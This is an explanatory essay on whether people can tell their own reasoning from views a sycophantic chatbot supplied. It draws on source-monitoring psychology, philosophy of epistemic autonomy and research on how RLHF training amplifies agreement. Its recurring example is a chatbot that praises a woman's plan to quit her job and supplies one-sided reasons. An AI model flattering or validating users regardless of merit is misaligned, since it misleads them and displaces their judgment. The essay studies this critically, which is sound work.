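# Can people tell their own reasoning from a view generated to please them?

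## What exactly is being asked?

The question is whether people can tell their own reasoning from a view that a chatbot generated to please them. The large language models behind chatbots (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce replies) tend to agree with, validate or praise the user whether or not this is warranted, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Psychologists use the term *source monitoring* for the judgments by which people work out where a memory, an idea or a belief came from. Those judgments can also fail in ordinary conversation between two people.

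Suppose a woman is half inclined to leave her job. She tells a chatbot that she has stopped learning there and has some savings. The chatbot calls the idea of leaving brave and well considered, and adds two reasons for it: her skills will become outdated if she stays, and moving will get harder every year. By the end of the evening she is sure she should leave, and a week later she tells a friend that she thought it through herself.

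Is she wrong? That depends on what she is claiming, and there are at least three claims she could be making.

### Content, conviction and merits

She could be claiming that the reasons were hers. This is about who produced the content, and the transcript mostly settles it: the complaint about learning came from her, the point about dating skills from the chatbot. (Some content has mixed parentage. Had the chatbot worked out that her savings would last six months, the fact would be hers and the arithmetic the machine's.)

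She could instead be claiming that her thinking, not the praise, made her sure. We can't tell from a transcript whether that is true. She began half inclined and ended certain, and anything in between might have convinced her, including the chatbot's reasons, the word "brave", or just an hour spent writing her situation down. An experimenter could randomly give praise to some people and withhold it from others, but that would show how much praise sways people on average, not what convinced her.

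Or she could mean that she had tested the plan and it had held up. That claim is partly about the chatbot, because it is true only if the chatbot's agreement depended on the merits of leaving. To check that, someone would have to run the conversation again with her leaning toward staying.

She can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Suppose she remembers which two reasons the chatbot supplied and never found either persuasive, but was swayed by the word "brave". She is right about the content and wrong about the conviction. Or suppose she has forgotten that the argument about skills came from the chatbot, but she spent the week testing it, rang two former colleagues, and would have reached the same decision had the chatbot made the argument without enthusiasm. Then she is wrong about the content but has a decent case that the conviction is her own. She might also be right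 about both and still mistake the chatbot's enthusiasm for a second opinion, when it would have been just as enthusiastic had she wanted to stay.

### When is a reply "generated to please"?

Sycophancy is easiest to define when a question has a known right answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a model that agrees with a user's claim that 18 − 12 is 5, but answers 6 when asked without that claim. The correct answer in the second case distinguishes sycophancy from ignorance. But a question such as whether to leave a job has no known right answer. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) does not require a false statement. It defines sycophancy as affirming the user in a way that displaces independent judgment, so warmth, politeness and genuine agreement do not count on their own.

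How would anyone recognize displaced judgment? By asking what the reply would have been otherwise. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, argue that the idea of sycophancy was causal all along: to call a reply sycophantic is to say that the same model, given the same facts, would have answered differently had the user taken a different stance. For the woman with the job this gives a usable definition. **The reply was generated to please if it would have been as favorable to her had she leaned the other way.**

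*SWAY* turns the idea into a number. Applied to her case, the score would be

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{"leave"} \mid \text{she leans toward leaving}) + \tau}{P(\text{"leave"} \mid \text{she leans toward staying}) + \tau}$$

where τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the chatbot recommends leaving in 90 of 100 conversations when the user leans that way, and in 30 of 100 when she leans toward staying, the ratio is 3 and S is about 0.48. A score of zero means that the leaning made no difference. (In the six models tested, scores came out mostly positive.) Bhalla and Gligorić restricted the models to one-word verdicts, though, so their score does not register tone, and tone is half of the woman's story. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) draws the line between the two: agreement is a matter of whether the model adopts the user's position, praise a matter of how positively it evaluates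 that position or the person holding it. A chatbot could decline to say whether she should resign and still tell her how brave she is. "Favorable" has to cover both.

"Had she leaned the other way" should mean that only her leaning changes. If a woman inclined to stay would also have mentioned that her daughter's treatment depends on the employer's insurance, then a different reply is a good one, since a model should respond to new evidence. The leaning that matters is what she hopes to hear, which may not be what she types. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, give the example of a user who writes that she thinks she did something wrong. A model pleases her by contradicting her and saying she did nothing wrong. They add that such cases are hard to judge from a single exchange, because personal questions have no agreed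 right answer to compare the reply with.

A real objection to the counterfactual definition is that it counts too many replies as generated to please, since a chatbot that always agrees will sometimes agree with people who are right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, reserve the word sycophancy for *inappropriate* agreement, meaning validation where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. If leaving is a good move for the woman, the support she got may be appropriate by their standard and may still have been generated to please by the counterfactual one. Their standard is better for grading a model's answers, but the counterfactual one better fits her position. She wants to know what she can conclude from the reply, and support she would have received in any case is no evidence about her plan, even if the plan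 is excellent. Similarly, in pure matters of taste, supporting whatever the user prefers is harmless but isn't evidence of anything.

A chatbot can generate a view to please someone without wanting anything. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the main difference from human flattery. A subordinate who flatters wants something, whereas a chatbot's agreement results from its training data, its training objective and its designers' choices, and may be entirely accurate. Saying that the view is generated "to please" is like saying that fur is there "to keep heat in", because in both cases a selection process kept whatever had that effect.

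### How training rewards agreement

The selection process that researchers have studied most is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In outline:

1. Developers take a model that can already produce sensible replies, collect several replies to the same prompt, and ask human raters which one they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give every reply a score. In the usual set-up, the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that raters prefer one reply to the other: 50% for equal scores, about 73% for a lead of one point.
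3. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that it produces higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

If raters even slightly prefer replies that side with the user, that preference passes into the scores and then into the chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain the mechanism in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the idealized case, training multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favors high-scoring replies. Suppose a chatbot initially sides with the user half the time, and every reply that sides with her scores one point higher than every reply that does not. After training, it sides with her 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2.

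In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, raters can be biased toward whatever the user seems to think, without favoring either leaving a job or keeping it. A reward model can therefore learn that agreement is good even from data that cover both sides of an issue evenly. This account of training leads to the same counterfactual definition. It also fits observed behavior. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that models validate either side of a moral conflict depending on whose perspective the prompt presents. It is less clear why raters would have this bias. They may find the agreeing reply kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

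Approval training does not push uniformly toward flattery. In one study, researchers took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief, generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. On the rest, the corrections scored higher, and picking the highest-scoring reply made the output less sycophantic.

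Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta give further reason to doubt the simple story. In three large collections of human preferences, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival only somewhat more often than it was less agreeable (the gaps were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points), and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But they point out that a collection full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the model to associate agreement itself with reward. They also found that values such as supportiveness can lead automated judges, which now do some of the rating, to score agreement higher. Adding a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, so a chatbot told that the woman is ambitious and restless may give her worse advice.

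Users also contribute to sycophancy. In two experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. If developers train on ratings like these, they pass the preference on to the next model.

### Two errors about source, and one that resembles them

Psychologists classify people's errors about the source of a memory by direction. An *internalization error* is attributing to oneself something that came from outside, as when a friend mentions a restaurant on Monday and on Friday you suggest it to her as your own discovery. An *externalization error* is attributing to an outside source something one produced oneself. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, by Johnson and Mitchell, describes a situation where this can happen, which is trying to tell whether one took one's medication or only thought about taking it. Someone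 who only thought about it but remembers swallowing the pill has mistaken a thought for an event. Both errors are possible because memories aren't labeled with their source, so people have to infer it.

Which error is more common seems to depend on the situation. In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) gave 45 volunteers familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", some with the second word missing for the volunteer to supply, and then asked which words they had been given and which they had imagined. Volunteers more often mistook imagined words for given ones (externalization) than given words for imagined ones (internalization). After conversations, the pattern can reverse. In-Mind's *Was that how it happened?* describes participants who credited recalled words to themselves more often than to their partners. A chat about a job resembles a conversation more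 than a list of word pairs, so internalization may be the likelier danger for the woman and her two borrowed reasons, but this is a guess based on that resemblance. Garrison, Bond and colleagues say only that the processes behind such judgments *might* extend to knowledge, attitudes and beliefs.

She can also make a mistake that fits neither definition. She tells the chatbot that she has stopped learning, and it replies that she has clearly outgrown the role. She correctly remembers that the chatbot said so and that she said much the same thing first, yet she counts two opinions in favor of leaving where there is one. This resembles externalization, since she credits her own view to an outside source. But her mistake is treating the chatbot's repetition of her view as independent support, and she could make it with the transcript open in front of her.

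### What would count as being able to tell?

Suppose she has twenty such conversations in a year and judges after each one whether the chatbot's support depended on the merits. At a minimum, she should be right more often than she would be by guessing. The count has to include conversations in which the support was earned, because someone who always answers "flattery" will catch every case of it without being able to tell the difference. People do much better than guessing on simple laboratory tasks. In *Testing continuum models of psychosis* (Garrison, Moseley and colleagues, 2017), healthy adults correctly sorted words they had seen from words they had imagined about 85% of the time, and words they had spoken from words the experimenter had spoken about 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But those were isolated words, tested within minutes, and the task tested only where the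 content came from, not what made anyone sure.

We can also ask whether people are more confident when they are right. If the woman is right about fifteen conversations out of twenty but equally sure about all twenty, she can't tell which five to reconsider. Someone who is right less often, but less sure when wrong, may be better off. Feeling certain does not guarantee being right. Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986), in *Qualities of the unreal*, quote a subject from an earlier hypnosis study who accepted the suggestion that loud noises had woken him one night and said he was "pretty damned certain" he had heard them.

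Resisting the influence is a separate matter, which neither accuracy nor well-placed confidence guarantees. Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer improved people's mood and their opinion of the computer even when they recognized it as insincere. The woman could correctly identify the praise as empty as she read it, be justifiably confident in that judgment, and still end up more inclined to resign. A person can also resist flattery without recognizing it. A stubborn man whom no chatbot ever sways may be unable to tell flattery from good advice, and he will resist both.

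## What makes a conviction a person's own?

To check whether people recognize their own convictions, we need some idea of what makes a conviction theirs. Philosophers have argued about this since Plato, whose dialogue *Meno* includes a case that resembles the woman and her chatbot. A questioner says he supplies nothing, and his pupil ends the conversation with a belief he did not have at the start.

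### The slave boy's theorem

Socrates wants to persuade his companion Meno that learning is recollection, the soul's recovery of things it already knows. He calls over a boy enslaved in Meno's household who has never studied geometry, draws a square with two-foot sides and so an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. In the translation that MIT OpenCourseWare publishes, Socrates says he only asks the boy questions and teaches him nothing, and he invites Meno to catch him if he does teach.

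The boy first proposes doubling the side to four feet. Socrates has him work out that this gives sixteen square feet, which is too many. The boy tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he doesn't know. Socrates puts four of the original squares together into one large square and draws a diagonal across each, so that the four diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. He asks whether each diagonal cuts its square in half, which it does. The tilted square contains four of these halves and the original square contains two, so the tilted square has twice the area, or eight square feet. The side the boy was looking for is therefore the diagonal of the original square. Socrates asks Meno whether the boy gave any opinion that was not his own, and Meno says they were all the boy's own.

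Many readers have disagreed. Bertrand Russell complained that Socrates has to ask "leading questions which any judge would disallow", in a passage from his *History of Western Philosophy* quoted in the blog post *Bertrand Russell on the Theory of Recollection in Plato's Phaedo and Meno* (2016). The same worry appears in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, that Socrates supplied the answer and the boy did not find it himself. The critics have a good deal of support in the text, since the boy's own two proposals are both wrong and Socrates draws the diagonal. But the boy does not agree with everything. He says no when Socrates asks whether four times as large is double, and he says he doesn't understand when asked how big the tilted square is. This is slight evidence that he would have objected if the questions had led to a false answer.

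In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates concedes that the boy doesn't yet *know* the theorem. His new opinions are like a dream, and they will become knowledge only if someone asks him the same things many times and in many ways. Socrates later says that a man with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will guide travelers as well as a man who knows the road. But true opinions are like the statues of Daedalus, which run away unless someone ties them down. A person ties an opinion down by "causal reasoning", in W.R.M. Lamb's 1924 translation, which means working out the reason why. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the *Meno* accepts that Socrates led the boy and even showed him the answer, the diagonal, in the form of a question. It gives more weight to how Socrates helped the boy see for himself that the answer followed from things he already believed.

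On this view, someone who gets an opinion from a chatbot can make it their own by working out the reasons for it. This works well in geometry, where a student can check each step against the drawing. It is less reassuring when the question is whether to resign from a job. A woman who works out why she should leave could perhaps have worked out, just as carefully, why she should stay, and having reasons makes people hold a mistaken opinion as firmly as a true one.

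### Four accounts of ownership

On the simplest account, a conviction is a person's own only if she reached it unaided, but this excludes too much. The woman's certainty wouldn't be hers, because two of her reasons came from the chatbot, but hardly anything else she believes would be hers either. She knows her date of birth because her parents told her, and she knows what a pension is because somebody explained it. Nothing she learned through teaching or testimony (philosophers' word for learning something by being told it) would count as her own. Nor would the boy in the *Meno* own his conclusion about the diagonal, since he reached it with the help of Socrates's questions.

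Philosophers who write about thinking for oneself now mostly reject this standard. In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) reject both an extreme and a weak form of epistemic egoism, roughly the position that a thinker should rely on her own faculties and not on other people's word. The subtitle of a book by J. Adam Carter and Neil Levy, which the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy* page lists for October 2026, describes independence as a myth. The standard is also too lenient in places. Someone who talks herself into a bad decision because she desperately wants it to be right still meets the standard, since she reached the decision unaided.

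A less demanding account uses Plato's remedy as the criterion, so the conviction is hers if she can give the reasons for it and understand them. She meets this criterion easily, because when her friend asks, she can explain how skills go out of date and why moving gets harder with age, and she can answer questions about both.

But the reasons she can give may not be the reasons that convinced her. Epistemologists distinguish having a good reason for a belief from *basing* the belief on it. A juror may be able to recite conclusive evidence of guilt and still be voting to convict because he dislikes the defendant's face. The woman could recite the argument about skills even if the word "brave" was what made her sure, and a chatbot that gives fluent reasons along with its praise makes this easy. (Experiments on invented reasons, described in a later section, suggest that people do this sincerely.)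 A stricter criterion would ask whether she would be less sure if a reason fell away. Suppose she learned that her skills were in great demand and would stay so for a decade. If she remained just as sure, the argument about skills may have played no part in convincing her, though her other reasons may also have been enough without it.

A different approach looks at how the woman would react to the history of her belief. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman proposed such an account for desires. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process by which it developed when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. He added that her reflection must be minimally rational, free of self-deception, and not under influences that inhibit reflection. If the account is extended to beliefs, the woman can reread the transcript,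 learn that the chatbot would have praised her just as warmly for staying, and see whether she still stands by her decision. The conviction was her own if this discovery doesn't bother her, but not if she concludes that she was sure only because the chatbot kept telling her she was brave.

An influence that changes a person's values may also change how she judges those values. Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the standard example. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, over many years, she has come to value philosophy above everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as gifted but values other things too. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers who give Beth Ann's values overnight, without Beth's knowledge. Beth wakes up eager to work all day. When she reflects on her new values, she approves of them wholeheartedly, because she is judging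 them by those same values. Mele concludes that Ann governs herself in this respect and Beth does not, because they came to their values differently, even though they are now psychologically alike.

A chatbot's influence is less drastic, but it raises the same problem. Suppose the woman has talked to it for months and it has often praised her for trusting her instincts. She reads the transcript, sees that she trusted her instincts, and is pleased. Christman's added conditions help only if we can tell which influences spoil reflection. Praise doesn't obviously inhibit reflection, and may even get people to reflect at length. To discount her reflection, we would already need to know which influences are acceptable, but we were supposed to learn that from her endorsement.

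Mele's diagnosis of Beth suggests the remaining account, that a conviction is a person's own if it was formed through her abilities rather than by bypassing them. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life, whereas Ann formed her values by using hers. Carter (2022), in *Autonomous Knowledge*, applies a similar requirement to knowledge. He starts from Keith Lehrer's thought experiment in which a surgeon secretly implants a device that measures the temperature and makes a man, Mr. Truetemp, believe whatever it reads. Truetemp's beliefs about the temperature are always accurate, but he has no idea why he holds them. Lehrer took the case to show that a reliable process is not enough for knowledge. Carter varies the case and concludes that knowledge requires an autonomous belief, one that, in the words of Tweedt's review, *Autonomous knowledge*, has "come about by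 the subject".

Carter's autonomy requirement is meant to be separate from justification, so a belief could meet either condition without the other. Sylvan, in *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*, calls this the bold new idea in the book. According to Carter, a true and justified belief is worth less if it isn't autonomous. His view is a history-sensitive externalism, which means that whether a belief is autonomous depends partly on how it arose, including facts about its past that the believer may be unable to detect. *The self saves the day!* (2024), a critical reply, disputes that Carter has established the autonomy requirement.

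For the woman, the appeal to abilities gives a mixed answer. The argument about skills reached her through her abilities, since she read it, understood it and compared it with what she knew. She also had to read the word "brave", but if it lifted her mood and her doubts shrank as a result, her judgment played little part. The main objection to the account is that flattery can work both through a person's abilities and around them, even though the distinction is clear enough for implants and brainwashing.

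Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, describes an intermediate case. Claire grew up believing that white people are superior and later learns that science doesn't support this. AI-driven feeds may surround her with people who agree with her, or show her a misleading correlation. This leaves her free to change her mind but makes it harder for her to do so. He compares it with nudging, as when a supermarket puts organic food where shoppers will see it first. On this account, an influence can weaken a person's control over her beliefs without bypassing her reasoning.

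That suggests treating ownership as a matter of degree, as Bracker and van Woudenberg do. They say a belief is typically made autonomous by such things as figuring it out oneself, not bypassing one's competences, and trusting others *with good reason*, so beliefs gained through teaching and testimony can qualify. The same tool can also affect people's autonomy differently. When a nine-year-old named Agnes uses the writing assistant Grammarly, they rate her autonomy as minimal, but if Agnes is a professional editor, it remains high. So it matters whether the woman has changed jobs four times or never. But even an experienced job-changer would need a reason to think the chatbot's enthusiasm depended on her plan, and the woman has none.

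Of the four accounts, the appeal to abilities best fits her claim that her own thinking made her sure. Her claim doesn't require that she decided without help, and the chatbot may have produced her fluency with the reasons or her satisfaction with how she came to her view. But the appeal to abilities is also the hardest account for her to apply to herself, because it depends on how her conviction actually arose.

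### Why looking inward doesn't reveal the source

Suppose her friend asks, "Do you believe you should leave?" She would normally answer by thinking about the job, the savings and the market for her skills, not by searching her mind for a belief. If she concludes that she should leave, she answers yes. Philosophers use the term *transparency* for the way people answer whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. Gareth Evans gave the classic example in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I consider the same facts about the world as I would if they asked whether there will be one.

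The procedure is reliable because when she weighs up the question and concludes that she should leave, she then believes that she should leave. But everything she considered was about the job. The fact that skills become outdated looks the same to her whether she noticed it herself, read it in a magazine or got it from a chatbot's answer generated to agree with her. She would give the same answer equally fast in every case. She can therefore use transparency to find out what she believes, but not where the belief came from.

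Richard Moran, who developed Evans's point in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), thinks it explains why people have a special authority about their own minds. When the woman says what she believes, she is making up her mind, and nobody can do that for her. He contrasts this with a patient in psychoanalysis who accepts, on the analyst's evidence, that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her, although she can't see the parent as having done anything to be angry about. The patient has learned about her attitude the way someone else might. Relying on such evidence is a rather poor way to find out what one believes, but it may be the only way to find out where a belief came from. The woman would have to study herself as an outsider would, using the transcript and her friend's recollections as evidence, and she would have no special authority about the result.

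The question "*Why* do you believe you should leave?" helps less than one would hope. It can mean "What considerations support leaving?" or "What events led you to this belief?" People naturally take it the first way, reconsider the job, and give the best reasons they can see now. She may sincerely mistake those reasons for an account of how she came to her belief.

Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people mostly don't keep track of why they came to believe things. In one of his examples, a student named Karen is told that an aptitude test shows she has a gift for science and music but little for history. She had done well in history, so she decides that the course must have been easy, and she plans to take more music. Days later she learns that the report was about somebody else. If people had to give up a belief once its original support was gone, Karen would now need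 to find and discard everything she had inferred from the report, including her view of the history course. Harman thought that people rarely remember enough about their inferences to do this, and that trying to would be a poor use of limited memory.

He also didn't think this was irrational. On his view, a person may keep a belief after forgetting her reasons for it, but should give it up when she comes to think those reasons were bad. This is a sensible rule for limited minds, since people would otherwise have to abandon most of what they learned at school. But the rule may not help the woman once she has forgotten her reasons. A year on, she may hear that her skills have become more valuable and never connect this with her certainty that leaving was right, because she no longer remembers that the certainty depended on her skills losing value.

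### Does it matter where a belief came from?

A skeptic might say that she shouldn't care where the idea came from. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is a mistake called the *genetic fallacy*. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, but that is no reason for chemists to reject the structure. Likewise, whether leaving is a good idea doesn't depend on who thought of it.

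Yet learning where a belief came from can be unsettling. G. A. Cohen gave an example from his own life in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford generally accepted a sharp distinction between statements true by meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried") and statements true because of how the world is. Those from Harvard, where W. V. Quine taught, generally rejected it. Cohen accepted the distinction and could argue for it, but he believed he would have rejected it, also with arguments, if he had gone to Harvard. He didn't think that having studied at Oxford was a reason to accept it.

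Philosophers call such things *irrelevant influences*, meaning causes of a belief that have no bearing on whether it is true. Katia Vavova argues in "Irrelevant Influences" (2018) that discovering one requires a change of mind only if the discovery gives a person good independent reason to think she is mistaken, that is, a reason that doesn't rely on the very thinking in question. Vavova rejects the stricter demand that a person find independent proof of her own reliability before trusting a belief. Pressed far enough, that demand would require the person to set aside everything she thinks, leaving her no way to assess anything. Nearly every belief has some accident in its past, so a rule that ruled out all such beliefs would not distinguish Cohen's or the woman's from anyone else's.

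So which origins should worry her? A natural reply is: those that would have pushed her toward the belief whether or not it was true. A thermometer influences beliefs about the temperature, and nobody minds, because it would have shown something else on a colder day. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is a different matter, even on a day when it happens to be right. If the chatbot would have been equally enthusiastic about staying, its enthusiasm is stuck in the same way. (What follows when evidence carries no information is the subject of a later section.)

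This reply also avoids the genetic fallacy, because it concerns how confident she should be and isn't an argument against leaving. Suppose her reasons alone would have made her 70% confident and the praise raised that to 95%. Learning that the praise was unconditional should take her back to 70%, but gives her no reason to go lower. The reply seems to meet Vavova's condition too, since evidence that chatbots raise people's confidence regardless of the merits would be a reason, independent of the facts about her job, to think her confidence too high. In practice, though, she can't tell by introspection how much of her confidence came from the praise.

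Insensitivity can also affect which reasons she hears. Both of the chatbot's reasons may be true, and she can check each against the facts regardless of its source. But if the chatbot picked them because she was leaning toward leaving, it may have left out two equally good reasons for staying. Checking the reasons she was given won't reveal the missing ones, so she may still have a badly one-sided view of the decision even if she can give, follow and verify every one of her reasons.

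The woman can test what influenced her view by repeating the conversation from the opposite position. Cohen could not test Oxford's influence on him by returning to 1961 and enrolling at Harvard instead, and whether that influence was sensitive to the truth is itself a hard philosophical question.

### Two accounts written for chatbots

Philosophers and psychologists have begun to propose concepts made for this situation. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, start from cognitive offloading, which means using the body or the surroundings to spare mental effort, as when people keep their passwords on a computer. In *belief offloading*, a person relies on something external to form, maintain or revise a belief. They give three conditions for it, which the woman's case can illustrate:

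- **Dependence.** The system's output is a "non-trivial causal factor" in her adopting the belief. The chatbot's framing helped to persuade her that she should leave.
- **Commitment.** She reasons from the belief or acts on it, for instance by resigning.
- **Persistence.** Her later thinking and behavior stay in line with what the system told her. A year on she is advising her friends not to stay where they have stopped learning.

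One of their examples is close to sycophancy. A user asks a model for help wording a message to a romantic partner about the partner's behavior. Drafting the message is ordinary cognitive offloading, but the model also validates the user's frustration and suggests that the partner was inconsiderate or immature. The user comes to believe that the partner lacks respect, starts an argument, and makes later decisions about the relationship on that basis.

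The four accounts above mostly concern a belief at the moment someone holds it. Guingrich and colleagues also consider how it affects the person's actions and other beliefs, since one adopted conclusion can support several more. They state that the dependence condition can hold even when the person feels entirely autonomous, because it concerns what caused the belief, not what she is aware of. They distinguish offloading from *delegation*, in which she hands over the research but makes the decision herself ("research this; I'll decide").

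The boundaries of belief offloading are less clear. Guingrich and colleagues say that an interaction counts as belief offloading if and only if it meets all three conditions, but also that offloading comes in degrees and that cases meeting only the first two may already qualify. A more serious worry is that the dependence condition may be too broad. They try to distinguish offloading from ordinary testimony by saying that the AI system generates or frames a claim in a way the person would not have managed independently, but any good teacher does this too. The slave boy would not have thought of the diagonal without Socrates, and if he later used it to mark out a field and went on believing it, he would meet all three conditions. The contrast with delegation is more promising, because it depends on whether someone endorses a claim mainly because the system endorsed it, but it brings back the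 old problem of finding out what the endorsement is based on. Guingrich and colleagues leave the "minimal ownership condition for belief" as a question for future research.

They also distinguish *assisted* offloading, where the person questions and refines what the system offers, from *automated* offloading, where she accepts a conclusion at face value. They regard the assisted kind as safer because the back-and-forth leaves room for challenge. That is doubtful with a sycophantic chatbot, because the woman could keep questioning it and receive a more elaborate version of her own leaning each time.

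In *Cognitive Sovereignty*, Konigsberg focuses on the believer rather than the belief. Cognitive sovereignty, a term Klein and Klein had used in 2025, is the capacity to remain the author of how one reaches conclusions. It combines three abilities: noticing when a system is constructing one's reasoning and not merely informing it, staying engaged with how one's judgments form, and telling a conclusion one reasoned out from one that one absorbed and approved afterwards. Konigsberg calls the last ability *authorship discrimination*, and it is very close to the ability to tell one's own reasoning from a supplied view.

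The concept adds an explanation of why such influence is easy to miss. Older writing on intellectual autonomy concerned pressures that people can usually see, such as propaganda or the opinion of the crowd. A chatbot's reply answers the user's own prompt, fits her circumstances and may echo her phrasing, so she experiences it as help or even as her own thought. Konigsberg also considers the objection that a chatbot might be part of the user's mind, as Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a well-used notebook can be. He answers that a notebook stores beliefs its owner already had, whereas a chatbot produces arguments its user may never have reached. And even if the chatbot is part of her thinking, she can ask whether she could still think without it.

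That question points to an ambiguity in the concept, because being able to produce an argument alone is different from knowing who produced it. The woman might remember exactly which two reasons the chatbot supplied, even if she could never have come up with them herself. Konigsberg counts both inabilities as signs of lost sovereignty but leaves open how the three component abilities relate, so it is unclear whether she would be sovereign. He acknowledges that nobody has an instrument for measuring the capacity. He also recognizes that part of the capacity is being able to notice when it erodes, so people who have lost most of it may be least able to report the loss.

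Konigsberg cites two studies by Fernandes and colleagues as evidence that people fail to separate what they worked out from what the AI did, but the studies don't quite show this. Participants, 246 in one study and 452 in the other, used ChatGPT to solve problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points better than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by about four points. They could have known perfectly well that ChatGPT did the work and trusted it too much.

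Neither his concept nor the studies account well for praise. If the chatbot had only called the woman's plan brave and given her no reasons, it would have constructed none of her reasoning. She would have had no displacement to detect, even if the praise had made her certain.

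## How does memory decide whether a thought came from inside or outside?

If Harman was right that people mostly don't keep track of how they came to believe things, then the woman who told her friend that she had thought it all through was working out an answer rather than consulting a record. She probably did this in a second or so, without noticing. Psychologists have a fairly detailed theory of how people do this.

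The theory grew out of the narrower problem of how people distinguish what they have perceived from what they have only thought about. In *Fact and fantasy*, Johnson, Taylor and Raye (1977) varied how often people saw each item and how often they had to recall it for a test. The more often people had recalled an item, the more times they believed they had seen it. In 1981, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published a theory of *reality monitoring*, the judgments by which people separate their own thoughts from what came from outside. In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended the theory to other confusions, such as mistaking a claim heard from a friend for one read in a magazine.

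### What people go by

Memories aren't labeled with their source, so people judge it from what a memory is like. In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison and colleagues list the theory's cues: sensory detail such as color or pitch, the time and place, the meaning and emotion of the event, and traces of mental effort, which psychologists call *cognitive operations*. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that she heard it on the radio. Memories of perceived events tend to have more detail about sensations, time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of cognitive operations. But these are average differences with a good deal of overlap, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking events.

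Experimenters can produce errors by altering either kind of cue. People have more trouble telling words they imagined from words another person really spoke if they imagined them in that person's voice rather than their own. They also get more confused about the origin of dreams they actually had than of dreams they made up, presumably because dreaming takes no deliberate effort.

Finke, Johnson and Shyi (1988), in *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns*, directly varied how much effort imagining took. They showed 96 students geometric outlines, some whole and some cut in half. Half the students imagined the missing part, and the rest simply looked. Some students saw outlines whose left and right sides matched, and others saw outlines whose top and bottom matched. An earlier group had found the first kind easier to complete mentally (1.86 against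 2.50 on a five-point scale of difficulty). Afterwards everyone saw whole outlines and had to say whether each had first appeared whole, as a half, or not at all. Students who had imagined the missing half were worse than the others at telling halves from wholes when the outlines were easy to complete, but not when they were harder.

The likely explanation is that completing something effortlessly leaves little memory of having done it oneself. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that the easy images may also have been more detailed, and their experiment can't separate the effects of ease and detail. They add that something partly seen and partly imagined should be especially easy to mistake for something seen. Much of a conversation with a chatbot is similarly part read and part imagined. The woman types half a thought, finishes it in her head while she waits, and then reads the finished thought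 on the screen. A week later she may credit the chatbot with a conclusion she had already reached herself.

### One judgment, step by step

The opposite mistake takes a few more steps. Suppose the friend asks why she wants to leave, and she says her skills will go out of date if she stays, a point the chatbot made.

The friend's question reminds her of the gist of the argument and the worry it caused her, but not of the sentence on the screen. The argument feels familiar before she has a sense of where it came from. When experimenters force people to respond very quickly, people can recognize an item sooner than they can tell whether they saw it or imagined it.

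She then compares what she remembers with what she would expect to remember from each possible source. If her brother had made the argument over dinner, she would expect to remember his voice, the table, or being annoyed with him. She remembers nothing like that. She does remember thinking about the argument, because she went over it on the train the next morning. Since she remembers a lot of thinking and no voice, the memory is much like her memories of her own ideas.

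How much evidence she needs depends on how serious a mistake would be. According to the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, people rely on quick judgments for most everyday remembering and check more systematically when the stakes are high. She might stop and think before signing a declaration that she had written something without AI, but she probably wouldn't when talking to a friend.

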